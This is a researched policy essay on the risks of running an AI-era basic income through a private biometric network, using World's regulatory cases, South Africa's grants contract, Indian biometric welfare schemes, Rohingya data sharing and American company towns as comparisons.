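Spain's agency acted three weeks before Portugal's, using an emergency power that lets a national authority impose measures for up to three months. The agency had received complaints that World gave people too little information, collected data from minors and did not let users withdraw their consent. It ordered the company to stop collecting data in Spain and to block the data it had already collected.

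World accused the agency of circumventing European law because the Bavarian office was already investigating. The procedural complaint was reasonable, but the emergency power exists for cases in which a national authority thinks it can't wait for the lead authority. A court in Madrid refused to suspend the order, finding that protecting the public outweighed the company's mainly financial interest. World later agreed to stay out of Spain until the end of 2024 or until the Bavarian office reached its decision.

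The Spanish agency's warning of February 2026 is a milder measure. Under European law, an authority can warn a company that its planned data processing would probably break the rules, but the warning does not prohibit the processing.

Children would be a bigger problem for a UBI than for World, which can admit only adults. A UBI would have to pay children, or at least pay parents on their behalf, and the fund would have to prevent two parents living apart from both claiming for the same child. Scanning children would mean collecting permanent identifiers from people too young to consent. The fund could use birth certificates instead where governments issue them reliably.

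### Excessive collection and transfers abroad

World's Orb photographed the faces and irises of 8,302 people in Hong Kong. The city's privacy commissioner found the face images unnecessary because staff at the sites could see that a real person was in front of the device. World could keep the data for up to ten years to train its own verification algorithms, which the commissioner considered too long, and its privacy notice was not available in Chinese. World disputed the findings. The commissioner did not find that OpenAI had received any of the images.

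South Korea fined World but let it continue. The country's commission found that the project had collected irises from nearly 30,000 people without properly explaining why or for how long, and had sent the data abroad without giving them the information the law required. The World Foundation and Tools for Humanity had to pay a total of about 1.1 billion won (roughly $830,000), or less than $30 for each person scanned. They also had to give users better information, offer deletion and check users' ages. These changes probably mattered more than the fine, which would not deter a company that expected each user to be worth much more than $30.

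Thailand's committee ordered World to delete the data of 1.2 million people, partly to prevent illegal transfers overseas. Deleting this much data costs World much more than South Korea's fine. Anyone in this group who wants a World ID again will need a new scan.

Indonesia's case was mainly about registration. After public complaints, the communications ministry suspended the project in May 2025 and summoned two local companies over possible breaches of the rules for electronic system operators. Tools for Humanity said it had voluntarily paused verification while it clarified which permits it needed.

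### Where World still operates

World has kept operating or expanded in many places. It opened in six American cities in May 2025. The United States has no general federal data protection law, and state laws on biometric data vary widely. By late 2024 World had identity partnerships in Malaysia and Taiwan. It still operates in Germany, despite the Bavarian order, and in South Korea, two of the five countries where it plans to concentrate.

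World has also expanded to Italy. In March 2024, before any Orbs were working there, Italy's data protection authority warned that scanning irises in exchange for tokens would probably break European law. It thought the promise of free tokens could prevent people from consenting freely. Such a warning leaves a company free to change its plans and proceed.

In rich countries, pressure to enrol may come more from employers than from poverty. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that in October 2026 World made its ID available to Zoom's business customers and offered to put Orbs in their offices. European regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely when their employer asks for data, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. Some of the first partners also have a financial interest in the network's growth. Torpey notes that Pantera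 Capital and the crypto arm of Bain Capital have both bought WLD.

Enforcement has therefore pushed World out of several poorer countries where a small basic income would help most, as has its search for paying customers. Regulators had good reasons to protect people there, but their orders and World's own strategy make it less likely that the network will ever be able to pay everyone on Earth.

### Altman's two roles

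Regulators in several countries concluded that World had broken data protection rules, or probably had. No authority is known to have found that World sold iris data or passed any to OpenAI, or to have ruled on whether Altman should run an AI company while holding a stake in an identity network. Sabbat's long account of the Brazilian case does not mention Altman's position at OpenAI, and the reported reasons for Colombia's final decision all concern consent, information and deletion. Indonesia's suspension and the São Paulo lawsuit go beyond data protection, but only to permits and the treatment of consumers.

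Several authorities could deal with part of the conflict:

- **Data protection authorities** could act if Tools for Humanity gave OpenAI personal data without a legal basis.
- **Securities regulators** will have more power once OpenAI sells shares to the public. Listed American companies must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, which would cover a large contract with Tools for Humanity if Altman's stake is substantial.
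- **The attorneys general of California and Delaware** oversee charitable assets, so they could object if OpenAI overpaid one of Altman's companies at the expense of the OpenAI Foundation.
- **Competition authorities** can stop one person from serving as an officer or director of two competing American companies. OpenAI and Tools for Humanity hardly compete at present, but they might if OpenAI began to sell identity checks.

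These rules protect users, investors, charities and customers. None of them clearly requires an authority to consider whether the person whose products displace workers should also influence the system that decides who gets compensation. A government that paid displaced workers through World could write such a requirement into its contract or the law creating the scheme, but it would have to do so before payments began, while it could still choose another operator.

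## Biometric identity and private contractors in public welfare

In 2017, South Africa's government struggled to replace the private company it had hired to identify welfare recipients by their fingerprints and pay their grants. Two weeks before the contract ran out, no other operator was ready to take over. The company's sister firms had also been selling loans, insurance and airtime to recipients. This is probably the closest real example of a redistribution system in which one business controls both identification and payment, though the company had not caused the poverty that the grants relieved.

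### The grants contract

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) administers grants for children, older people and people with disabilities, among others. In February 2012 it gave Cash Paymaster Services (CPS) a five-year contract to pay out the grants. McLeod (2013), in *R10bn social grants contract ‘invalid’*, put the contract's value at R10 billion (about $1 billion) and the number of recipients at about 15 million. CPS belonged to Net1, a technology company listed in Johannesburg and New York. CPS recorded recipients' fingerprints and gave them payment cards linked to accounts at a partner bank.

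SASSA was pleased with the results. In *Allpay Consolidated Investment Holdings (Pty) Ltd and Others v Chief Executive Officer* (2014), the Constitutional Court of South Africa recorded the agency's claims that nearly 21 million people, or 99.76% of beneficiaries, had re-enrolled, that the fee for paying each person had fallen from R32 to R16.44, and that the re-registration had left R2 billion unspent. The unspent money is a gain if it would otherwise have gone to fraudsters. But the other 0.24% is about 50,000 people, and the figures don't show how many of them were frauds and how many were entitled to a grant but failed to register.

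A losing bidder, AllPay, challenged the award, and in November 2013 the court declared it invalid. SASSA had not checked CPS's claims about black economic empowerment, which counts in South African procurement. It had also failed to tell bidders clearly what biometric verification it required. SASSA considered only one bidder in the second stage, so it had no prices to compare. AllPay's expert estimated that choosing AllPay would have saved R926 million over five years, though AllPay had an interest in a high estimate. The biometric requirement had weakened competition before CPS enrolled anyone under the contract. The same problem would arise if a government required a type of iris scan that only one company could perform.

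### How the deductions worked

CPS earned a fee for paying out grants, and other Net1 subsidiaries profited by selling financial products to the recipients, as Torkelson described in *The World Bank's role in SA's social grants payment system*. Recipients who took a loan or a funeral policy authorised the seller to collect what they owed from their bank accounts. The seller could collect the money as soon as the grant arrived, before the recipient withdrew any cash.

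A pensioner with a grant of R1,600 a month might borrow R1,000 and agree to repay R1,200 over six months. The lender would take R200 from each grant. If she also paid R60 for a funeral policy and R40 for airtime, she would collect R1,300. Net1's lender had much less reason than an ordinary lender to fear that she would spend the money before repaying, because the state paid her on a known date into an account that the lender's sister company had set up. Such security makes loans cheaper to provide, but it also gives the lender less reason to ask whether the borrower can afford one.

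The arrangement could also distort the bidding for the main contract. If the products sold to this pensioner earned Net1 R30 a month, the group would earn nearly three times as much from her as from the R16.44 fee alone. A company that expects this extra income can afford to pay grants at a loss, and a government that compares only the fees will mistake its low bid for a good deal.

Black Sash, a South African human rights organisation that campaigned against the deductions, calls this lending reckless in *Social grants challenging reckless lending in South Africa*. Torkelson later wrote a book about the deductions, based on seven years of fieldwork. Polity's *Predatory Welfare* (2026) summarises her argument that lenders manipulated recipients, most often black women, into borrowing against their grants and drew them into cycles of debt. Such fieldwork is good evidence of how people got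 into debt, but it can't establish what share of recipients did.

The loans can be defended on the grounds that poor people need credit too, and that an informal lender may charge more and keep the borrower's card as security. In May 2017 a High Court judge agreed with Net1 that the government's rules on deductions did not stop recipients from authorising debits from their own accounts. The World Bank, which promotes access to financial services, had invested R1.6 billion in Net1 the year before. These arguments support lending to recipients in general, but they are not a reason for the lender to belong to the same group as the company that pays the grants.

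In 2014 the Constitutional Court said it was unclear how well the contract protected recipients' confidential information, or how far a contractor could later profit from it. In 2017 it limited the use of payment data to paying grants and other purposes approved under the law. It also barred anyone from inviting recipients to "opt in" to sharing their information for marketing. This is stricter than requiring consent, because no one may even ask for it. Brazil's regulator reasoned similarly about World's payments for scans, since people who badly need money are in a poor position to refuse.

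### Why the government could not switch

In 2014 the court kept the unlawful contract running because cancelling it at once might have left millions of people unpaid. It ordered SASSA to hold a new tender for a five-year contract, because a shorter one would have favoured CPS. CPS had already spent R1.3 billion on equipment and other capital costs, and a rival would need years of fees to recover a similar outlay.

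The judges also ruled that CPS had taken on public duties along with the work. It was the "gatekeeper" of the right to social security, so it could not stop the work before a replacement was ready. It had no right to benefit from its unlawful contract and had to account publicly for what it earned. These strong protections came from South Africa's constitution, which guarantees access to social assistance. A court in a country without such a right might have had to treat the dispute as an ordinary commercial one.

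SASSA then failed to use the time it had gained. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa in *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017), the agency decided in October 2015 not to award the new tender and promised to pay the grants itself from April 2017. By April 2016 its project manager knew this was impossible. CPS suggested an extension in May, and several lawyers advised SASSA to inform the court. The minister, Bathabile Dlamini, said she learned of the problem only in October. SASSA finally applied to the court on 28 February 2017, a month before the contract expired, and withdrew the application a day later on Dlamini's instructions.

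On 17 March the court accepted that CPS was the only organisation able to pay the grants in April. The state-owned Post Office said it could take over soon, but the court had no way to test this claim in time. CPS wanted to negotiate new terms, and lock-in had given it an extremely strong bargaining position. The judges instead extended the old contract for 12 months on the same terms, and let CPS ask the Treasury to review the price. They admitted that this pushed at the limits of their powers.

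Owning the data did not end the government's dependence on CPS. AllPay had argued in 2014 that the fingerprints belonged to SASSA, so a new contractor could use them without enrolling everyone again. CPS replied that a successor would need new cards, and probably new bank accounts and a new registration as well. Even if AllPay was right, SASSA had nobody ready to use the data. A government that paid a UBI through a private network would need a second operator that had already practised making the payments, which would cost money even in years when the backup was not needed.

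### How the contract ended

The Post Office took over most payments during 2018, but SASSA still needed CPS to pay people who collected cash at pay points. On 23 March the Constitutional Court of South Africa ordered CPS to keep paying them, and it gave its reasons that August in *South African Social Security Agency and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2018). A panel of experts had to send the court monthly reports. CPS stopped paying grants at the end of September 2018, a year and a half after its original contract should have expired.

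The consequences for those responsible were modest. Politicsweb's *ConCourt ruling on Dlamini, SASSA debacle a victory* (2018) reported that Dlamini had to pay 20% of the campaigners' legal costs herself. CPS lost a separate case over R316 million that SASSA had paid it for registering people, and went into liquidation in 2020. Its collapse shows the risk of relying on repayment orders, since a subsidiary may have little money left by the time a court rules against it.

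Public payment had problems too. In 2020 it emerged that employees of the Post Office's banking arm had copied its master encryption key, and the bank faced replacing about 12 million cards.

### Gains in Andhra Pradesh

Biometric payments can also work well, even with private contractors. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied fingerprint payment cards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which used them to pay pensions and the wages of people on a public employment scheme. Under the old system, when a worker earned 100 rupees, an official might report 150, hand over 90 and keep 60. With a card, the worker had to give a fingerprint and received a receipt, which made it harder for officials to overreport wages or underpay workers.

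The economists drew lots to decide which of 157 sub-districts, home to 19 million people, would get the cards first. About two years later they compared the areas that had started with those still waiting:

- Workers received their wages 5.8 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment.
- Households' earnings from the employment scheme rose by 24%, while the government spent no more on it. The share of money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%.
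- The share of households that had worked on the scheme rose by 7.1 points, and access to pensions did not change.
- About nine in ten people who had used the new system preferred it.

The reduction in missing wages was worth an estimated $38.5 million a year, over nine times the cost of the new payment system. A further, non-randomised comparison linked the faster payments to the new organisation, and the fall in theft to the fingerprint checks.

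Banks and technology firms ran the system for a 2% commission on the payments they delivered. The state used several banks, assigning each district to one bank and its partner firm. When the banks in eight districts made little progress, the state reassigned their contracts to banks that had already succeeded elsewhere. South Africa could not do this because CPS handled payments for the whole country. Sellers also had less to collect from the accounts, since in practice people used them only to withdraw their benefits.

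The state kept paying people who had no card. An agent gave them cash and recorded it on a paper list. Even after two years, only about half of all payments in these areas used the cards, so requiring them would have left many people without money. The state accepted the risk of fraud that comes with paper records.

### Losses in Jharkhand

The same economists found a very different result in Jharkhand, another Indian state, which required people buying subsidised food to prove their identity through Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) combined a randomised experiment with a study of later changes. The experiment covered sub-districts with about 15 million recipients. In some, ration shops had to check customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, while the others kept the old forms of identification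 for the time being.

The fingerprint checks alone did not reduce theft. They made buying food slightly more costly and troublesome, and households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less. One likely reason the checks did not reduce theft is that a fingerprint proves that the customer came to the shop but not how much grain she took home, so a dealer could record 20 kilograms and give her 18.

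In 2017 the state began using the new electronic records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. If a shop had received 100 sacks and recorded sales of 80, it should have had 20 left, so the state would send only 80 the next month. But if the dealer had already sold those 20 sacks illegally, he would be 20 short and could pass the loss on to his customers. Theft fell substantially during this period, but so did the amount of food people received.

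Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during Jharkhand's reforms. For many the loss may have been temporary, but a missed month of food is serious for a poor family. The reforms cut off at least 120 times as many people as false matches would in a billion enrolments at World's stated error rate, so accurate matching prevents only a small part of what can go wrong. A person can also lose benefits because a clerk mistyped a number, the shop has no signal, or the rules changed before she heard about it.

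Drèze and several co-authors argued in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the economists' public summary of these findings was misleading. They considered the grain policy a short-lived episode that did little to change the diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and his colleagues defended their interpretation. The two sides differ mainly over how much the reforms contributed to the later fall in theft, and neither found that fingerprint checks alone had helped. For a basic income, the number of people cut off matters more than this dispute.

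Andhra Pradesh's manual payments probably explain much of the contrast with Jharkhand. Andhra Pradesh also brought in new people to hand out the money, whereas Jharkhand left the same dealers in charge of the grain. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar later compared the two studies and made five suggestions, the first of which was to build in safeguards.

### Refugees' data in Myanmar

Biometric records can harm people even when every payment arrives. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government began registering them jointly, taking fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Registered refugees received a card they needed for food, health care and other aid.

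Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reported that Bangladesh had sent Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 refugees so that Myanmar's government could decide who might return. The lists included biometric and other data, and from 2019 they drew on data collected by UNHCR, including images of thumbprints. Of 24 refugees interviewed, 23 said they had thought the registration was only for counting people and giving them aid. One of them later found that somebody had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar on a receipt printed only in English. The 24th had been asked whether his data could be shared, but he feared losing his card if he refused. Twenty-one of the 24 went into hiding after learning that Myanmar had cleared them for return.

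UNHCR rejected these findings in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021). It said that staff had asked about sharing data with Myanmar as a separate question and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. Families who refused still received the same aid. The agency also had a serious reason to keep such records, because most Rohingya lack documents showing that they come from Myanmar, and proof of where they lived may one day help them go home.

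Twenty-four interviews can't establish how many of the hundreds of thousands of people registered misunderstood the question. But UNHCR staff acknowledged to Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees or carried out a full assessment of the data's effects. They said the vast majority had agreed to share their data, but did not say how many had refused. That number would be useful because refusals would show that at least some people had felt free to say no.

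Myanmar is still checking the list of 828,824 people. By the end of July 2026, it had checked 426,545 of them and accepted 308,797 as former residents, according to Associated Press' *Over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). It could not verify 113,507 others, and it linked the remaining 4,241 to what it called terrorist activities. Plans to return the refugees have not succeeded so far, so nobody knows what will happen to those 4,241 if they go back, and they can't withdraw their names from the files of the government they fled.

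World's design is better in this respect. A fund that received only a zero-knowledge proof from each person would have no fingerprints or iris codes to pass on. It would lose some of this advantage if it paid into ordinary bank accounts, because it would hold a list of names that a government could demand.

### Where the harm came from

Most of these harms had several causes. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether each harm would have happened under a public operator, or without biometrics.

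| Harm | Main cause | With a public operator | Without biometrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net1 companies collecting debts from grants | Private interest | Unlikely, unless the operator also sold loans | Possible with any bank card |
| No replacement for CPS in 2017 | Weak administration and the cost of switching | Less likely | Still possible |
| Recipients losing food rations in Jharkhand | Poorly managed biometric reform | Happened under a state programme | Much less likely |
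| Rohingya data reaching Myanmar | Decisions by officials | Happened under public bodies | Names could still have gone |

Net1 profited from the first harm and would have profited from the second if the court had let it raise its price. But CPS had warned SASSA about the deadline, and the court blamed the agency and the minister for the crisis. Private dealers ran many of Jharkhand's ration shops, and some stole grain, but the state made the new rules. UNHCR had no shareholders. Replacing a company with a public body would therefore address the sale of loans but leave much of the other harm.

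Biometrics directly caused fewer of these harms than critics sometimes suggest, and in Andhra Pradesh they clearly reduced theft. They did the most damage where a failed check meant a person got nothing.

A frontier developer that ran a UBI would have the same opportunity as Net1 to sell products to the people it paid. It might offer an AI subscription that recipients needed to find work, and deduct the price from each payment. If the developer also helped fund the payments, it would save money whenever it turned someone away, whereas CPS lost a fee.

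## Company towns and payment in scrip

Net1's lending businesses in South Africa could collect what welfare recipients owed because a sister company paid the grants. A century earlier, many American employers had the same advantage over their own workers. In a company town, one business owned the workplace, the houses and often the only shop. Some of these businesses also paid wages in scrip, which was tokens or credit that only the employer's own shops accepted at full value. By 1922, almost 80% of West Virginia's miners lived in company houses and shopped at company stores, according to e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia.

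### What an employer gained

An employer that also sells to its workers can reduce their real pay without changing their wages. If a miner earns $50 a month and spends $35 of it on rent and groceries from the company, a 10% rise in both costs him as much as a $3.50 pay cut. A recruit comparing two mines will probably ask about wages before store prices.

The employer also deducted rent and shop bills from wages before paying the worker, so it collected what he owed before any other creditor could. It had further power over him in a dispute because a striker could lose his home along with his job.

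Companies also had ordinary reasons to build towns. A company opening a mine in an empty valley needed houses for the miners, and few outside builders would invest in a place where the mine might close within ten years. A well-built town could also attract better workers, which was the plan at Pullman.

### Wages and rents at Pullman

George Pullman's company built and ran railway sleeping cars. In 1880 it began building a town for its workers on nearly empty land south of Chicago, with brick houses, indoor plumbing, parks and a library. Pullman set the rents to earn 6% a year on the investment, but the town never earned that much, according to the National Park Service's *A Brief Overview of the Pullman Story*. When a partner in Procter & Gamble asked him about building a model town for a soap factory, he advised against it. The company was its workers' landlord, but it rented the town's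 shops to outside traders and paid wages by cheque rather than in scrip.

In 1893 a depression hit the railways and orders for new cars collapsed. The United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike*, part of the report of a federal inquiry, found that wages at Pullman fell by an average of about 25% between September 1893 and May 1894, while rents stayed the same. George Pullman and Thomas Wickes, the company's second vice-president, put the average cut at 19% in *The Strike at Pullman*. In Hanover College's *Statement from the Pullman Strikers*, the workers claimed cuts of 30% to 70%.

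When rent is fixed, a pay cut reduces what a worker has left after rent by a larger percentage than it reduces his pay. A worker who earned $50 a month and paid $15 in rent had $35 left. After a 25% pay cut he had $22.50, or 36% less. Short hours made this worse. A critic's pamphlet described a skilled man who had earned $9.07 for 12 full days' work and paid $9 of it in rent. Wickes identified him as a painter and objected that he had worked less than 44 hours, but confirmed the pay and the rent. Half a month's rent would therefore have left the man with seven cents.

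The Pullman company had a serious case for cutting wages. It won contracts by bidding below cost, which raised the number of people in its shops from under 1,100 to nearly 3,300. Pullman and Wickes reported a net loss of $52,069 on the work it took between August 1893 and April 1894. The commission thought the company had kept the shops open mainly for its own benefit, partly so that rents would keep coming in. If so, being a landlord gave the company another reason to keep its tenants employed.

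The Pullman company's case on rents was weaker. It argued that competition from other car builders forced it to cut wages, but when Chicago's Civic Federation suggested that competition should also apply to rents, the company replied that wages and rents were separate matters. The commission found Pullman's rents 20% to 25% higher than those for similar homes nearby, leaving aside the town's beauty and sanitation. Wickes answered that the cheaper houses were mostly wooden, on unpaved streets without sewers, and that the company had not raised rents when wages rose. Both the commission and Wickes may be right, but a family that could no longer afford paved streets and flower beds could stop paying for them only by moving.

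A rent cut would have cost the company little. It had built about 2,200 homes and reported an average rent of $10 a month, so a 25% cut on every home would have cost $66,000 a year. According to the United States Strike Commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, dividends rose by $360,000 to $2.88 million in the year to July 1894, while total wages fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million. The company's main business was running sleeping cars, and Wickes objected to using income from one business to cover losses in another. His objection is a reason not to build cars at a loss forever, but it hardly explains why the company could not lower rents for a year or two.

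The company also maintained that nobody had to live in the town, and that less than a third of its shop workers were tenants. By its own figures, another third were lodgers there. The commission believed that people stayed in Pullman because they feared the company would favour its tenants when work was scarce. The evidence for such favouritism is weak. After the strike, tenants' share of the workforce fell from 31% to 20%, though many of them had been strikers. But the suspicion alone might have been enough to keep a worker from moving out in the winter of 1893.

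The commission described another conflict of interest at Pullman. The company paid a doctor to treat injured workers and to get a written statement from each one about the cause of the injury. He usually urged the patient to accept whatever settlement the company offered, and if the patient sued, he was usually a witness for the company. The commission had no evidence that he had abused his patients' confidence, but it saw that the arrangement served the company well.

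### The strike and the court order

About 2,500 workers walked out on 11 May 1894, and the company laid off the 600 who stayed. It refused arbitration. Pullman said that whether the shops were losing money was a fact that no third party's opinion could change. In late June, members of the American Railway Union stopped handling trains with Pullman cars, which crippled rail traffic nationwide. The federal government sent troops, and fighting around Chicago killed dozens of people, according to the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*.

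The strike failed, and the shops reopened in August. The Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890* estimates that Pullman's workers lost at least $350,000 in wages. The company made little effort to evict people or collect overdue rent. In the version of their statement in *The Pullman Strike and Boycott (June, 1894)*, the strikers said they had owed $70,000 when they walked out. They thought the company feared public opinion and planned to deduct the debt from their wages once they returned. But $70,000 would be about $68 for each shop worker who rented from the company, or nearly seven months' rent at $10. The company had let its tenants fall that far behind, so it was not simply trying to get as much money from them as it could.

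The commission advised employers to recognise unions and use conciliation and arbitration (excerpts in Teaching American History, *Report on the Chicago Strike*). That would have given workers some say over their terms without their having to leave or strike.

Illinois went further and broke up the town. The state's attorney general had sued the company for exceeding its charter, and in October 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled mostly in his favor, with three judges dissenting (*People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co.*). The charter allowed the company to make railway cars and own the land this required. The majority thought the town was so close to Chicago that private builders and shopkeepers would soon have supplied whatever the workers needed. They contrasted Pullman with remote mines and sawmills, where an employer might have to provide housing. They accepted that the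 company's motives may have been partly charitable, but held that it was against public policy for a corporation to own a whole town, including its streets and schools.

The company had to sell all its non-industrial land. It got an extension and did not sell most of the town until 1907, when residents had the first option to buy.

### A miner's pay in scrip

Scrip was usually an advance on wages. Suppose a miner earns $50 a month, draws $20 in scrip before payday, and spends it at the company store. On payday the company deducts the $20, along with $8 for rent and $4 for blasting powder and lamp oil, and pays him the remaining $18 in cash. ExplorePAHistory reproduces an account of Pennsylvania's coalfields that describes similar deductions, with rents of $4 to $10 a month for English-speaking miners.

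Now suppose he needs cash before payday to see a doctor in the next town. The company won't exchange scrip for cash, so he sells $10 of it to a trader for $7.50. On payday the company still deducts the full $10. If payday is two weeks away, he has in effect borrowed $7.50 at 33% interest for those two weeks.

Discounts of this size were common. e-WV reports that traders took 25% or more, while independent stores nearby often accepted scrip at 10% to 30% below face value. *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?* (1986), by the economist Price Fishback, cites a federal inquiry that found buyers in West Virginia paying 65% to 85% of face value for scrip in 1908. Most companies there prohibited such sales.

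Scrip reduced the amount of cash a company needed to hold and brought customers to its store. Stores owned by Stonega, a Virginia coal company, made a net profit of 10% to 15% of sales between 1910 and 1915, so the miner's $20 of scrip might have earned his employer $2 to $3. After that the margin averaged about 6%, a useful but modest profit.

### Laws against scrip

Britain banned "truck", or payment in goods, long before most American states did. The Truck Act of 1831 required employers in many trades to pay wages in coin, and a worker who had received goods instead could sue for the money. Parliament extended the protection to most manual workers in 1887. But the 1831 act let employers deduct rent if the worker agreed in writing, so a similar law in Illinois would not have affected Pullman's rents.

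In the United States, judges sometimes blocked such laws. Pennsylvania passed one in 1881, requiring mines and factories to pay regularly and in lawful money. Five years later the state's supreme court struck it down in a case about an ironworker paid partly in store orders. The judges held that adults were free to agree to be paid in goods. People who object to Brazil's ban on payment for iris scans make much the same argument.

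Unions supported West Virginia's 1891 scrip law, as did independent merchants, who were losing customers to company stores. The law allowed scrip only as a promise to pay the same amount in legal money. Companies could therefore keep issuing it as an advance on pay, and the state did not enforce the law. In 1925, according to e-WV, the coal companies' lobbyists wrote a new law that made scrip non-transferable. This took away miners' legal means of turning scrip into cash before payday, though it could look like a measure against traders who profited from miners' need for cash.

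Scrip lasted until the late 1950s, when changes in state and federal law and in the economy ended it, according to Appalachian History's *Company Store Scrip* (2018).

### Fishback's evidence that miners could leave

Fishback examined prices, payrolls and government inquiries from the early 1900s and found much less exploitation than in the popular picture of company stores, which comes from songs like "Sixteen Tons", whose singer owes his soul to one. Company stores generally charged about the same as independent stores nearby. Stores at some isolated mines charged more, partly because of transport costs, but higher wages may have made up for it. In one West Virginia district, extra freight explained about half of the price difference for flour but only 22% for oats. Most miners were not in debt to the store, and they received cash on payday.

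His main explanation is that companies had to compete for miners. One operator cut his store prices "to the bone" to attract workers during a boom. Between 1910 and 1923, 16% to 37% of the men who travelled to Stonega's mines at the company's expense left without working there, often for other mines.

*Unfettered*, a sympathetic blog post, quotes a later review by Fishback at length. In 1921 about 115 people left coal mining jobs for every 100 employed in them, almost the same rate as in factories before the First World War. Rents in company towns were similar to those in many cities, or lower. Fishback also thought renting helped miners, because a man who owned a house beside an isolated mine would find it harder to leave. He acknowledged that employers had a less generous motive too, because strikers could not stay in company houses and 
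keep replacements from moving in.

The turnover figure overstates how easily miners could leave, because it includes people who were fired or laid off, and 1921 was a recession year. The conference paper *Accounting for Coal Miners in West Virginia* describes Fishback's dispute with David Corbin, who argued in 1981 that mine operators exploited their workers. Corbin's view is still the usual one. He relied on miners' data and testimony, while Fishback used broader economic data. Conditions at the worst mines can be obscured by averages or seem typical in testimony. Even so, Fishback's evidence on prices is hard to dismiss, and he accepts that conditions varied with how badly companies needed workers.

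If he is right, the harm a company town could do depended on the cost of leaving it. Suppose moving to another mine costs a miner $30 in fares and lost pay, and he expects to stay there a year. If his present employer overcharges him by more than $2.50 a month, he saves money over that year by moving. But if no other mine is hiring, he may put up with almost anything that leaves him better off than having no job.

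Pullman fits this account well. The commission found that rents had caused no complaint before June 1893, while the company was paying good wages. The company owned the houses throughout, but the depression then left workers with few other places to go.

### Ford's conditions for the five-dollar day

In January 1914 the Ford Motor Company announced that it would pay workers $5 a day, but much of this was a share of profits with conditions attached. According to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, a man earning $2.30 a day received another $2.70 if he met the company's requirements, which included abstaining from alcohol and not physically abusing his family.

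Ford created a Sociological Department to check workers' eligibility. Its investigators visited homes and looked into bank deposits, children's school attendance and divorce filings, according to The Henry Ford. The company then sorted its workers into four categories to decide who qualified. For a worker earning $2.30 a day, the decision affected 54% of his income.

Some of the conditions were good for workers' families, and a company that more than doubles a man's pay may reasonably hope he won't waste it. Ford workers could also quit and earn an ordinary wage elsewhere. But the company wrote the rules, gathered the evidence and decided who qualified for the bonus. A worker who thought an investigator had misjudged his home had to complain to the same company that paid it.

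A universal basic income has no such conditions by definition, but its operator could introduce some through its terms of use, for example by suspending accounts for certain purchases or for posts it considered abusive. Ford needed a department of investigators to learn how people lived, whereas a payment app already records what its users buy.

### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

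Several writers have compared modern technology companies with company towns. UnHerd discusses the Orb alongside Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that pays workers outside the US and India in gift balances. Workers can spend these only at Amazon and can't transfer them, so the balances closely resemble scrip. WLD is less like scrip because users can sell the token for cash.

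The New Republic's *Trump’s “Freedom Cities” Are a Devious Scam* calls the start-up cities promoted by technology investors repackaged company towns, and names Altman as one of those investors. Its author grew up in a Wyoming coal town and collected an oral history of the old camps. The article is about who governs land, so it is only indirectly relevant to compensation for lost jobs.

ppb1701's blog post *You Load Sixteen Tokens, What Do You Get?* compares scrip with a plan by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to give engineers AI tokens (units of AI use) worth about half their base pay. The comparison is weak because the engineers would get the tokens on top of a large cash salary and use them to do their jobs, whereas coal miners had to buy their own blasting powder. It would be stronger if the tokens replaced part of the salary.

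A payment to displaced workers differs from all of these because the recipients don't work for the company. They would avoid some of the dangers of a company town, since they could live and shop anywhere and the developer would not be their landlord or boss. But they would also lack the miners' main protection. Coal companies kept their prices down because they needed miners, and Pullman's workers could at least shut the shops for 12 weeks. A developer doesn't need the labour of people its AI has replaced, and if it funds their income, it has no reason to keep them as recipients. Competition could still protect them if they could choose between several operators that each earned a fee per user.

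The form of payment matters less than it did in the coalfields, as long as people receive money or something they can sell. Universal basic compute would be more like scrip if the supplier banned resale, as West Virginia's 1925 law did.

Leaving could be much harder for a displaced worker than it was for a miner. The miner in the example above paid $30 once and then earned a similar wage at another mine. Suppose a displaced translator receives $1,000 a month through a single global network and could get only $400 a month in public assistance without it. Leaving would cost her $600 a month, or $72,000 over ten years. Moving abroad would not help, because the same network would identify her there.

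Nobody depends on World today as miners depended on the company store, because World provides no one with a regular income. But Pullman's tenants had few complaints about their rents until the depression. If AI put many people out of work at once, they would have the fewest alternatives when they most needed the payments.

A government might also find such a network harder to break up than a company town. Pullman's company could sell its houses separately without making them less useful, but a register that prevents double claims would lose its value if a court split it into independent parts.

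## Ways to separate the funder, the operator and the judge

A court could not usefully split such a register once people depended on it, so a government would have to divide control of the system before payments began. It could learn from three earlier American funds that made companies compensate people they had harmed: BP's fund for victims of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the Manville trust for people made ill by asbestos, and the Black Lung fund for disabled coal miners. The totals below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Audit of Gulf Coast Claims Facility Results in $64 Million*, the law firm Motley Rice and the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

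| Fund | Source of money | Who decides claims | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP claims facility, 2010–12 | BP | A law firm that BP hired | $6.2 billion to over 220,000 claimants |
| Manville trust, since 1988 | Shares, bonds, insurance money and cash from the bankrupt company | Trustees appointed by a court | Over $5 billion to more than a million claimants |
| Black Lung fund, since 1978 | A tax on coal, plus government loans | The Labor Department, with appeals to judges | $115 million in benefits planned for 8,601 people in 2027 |

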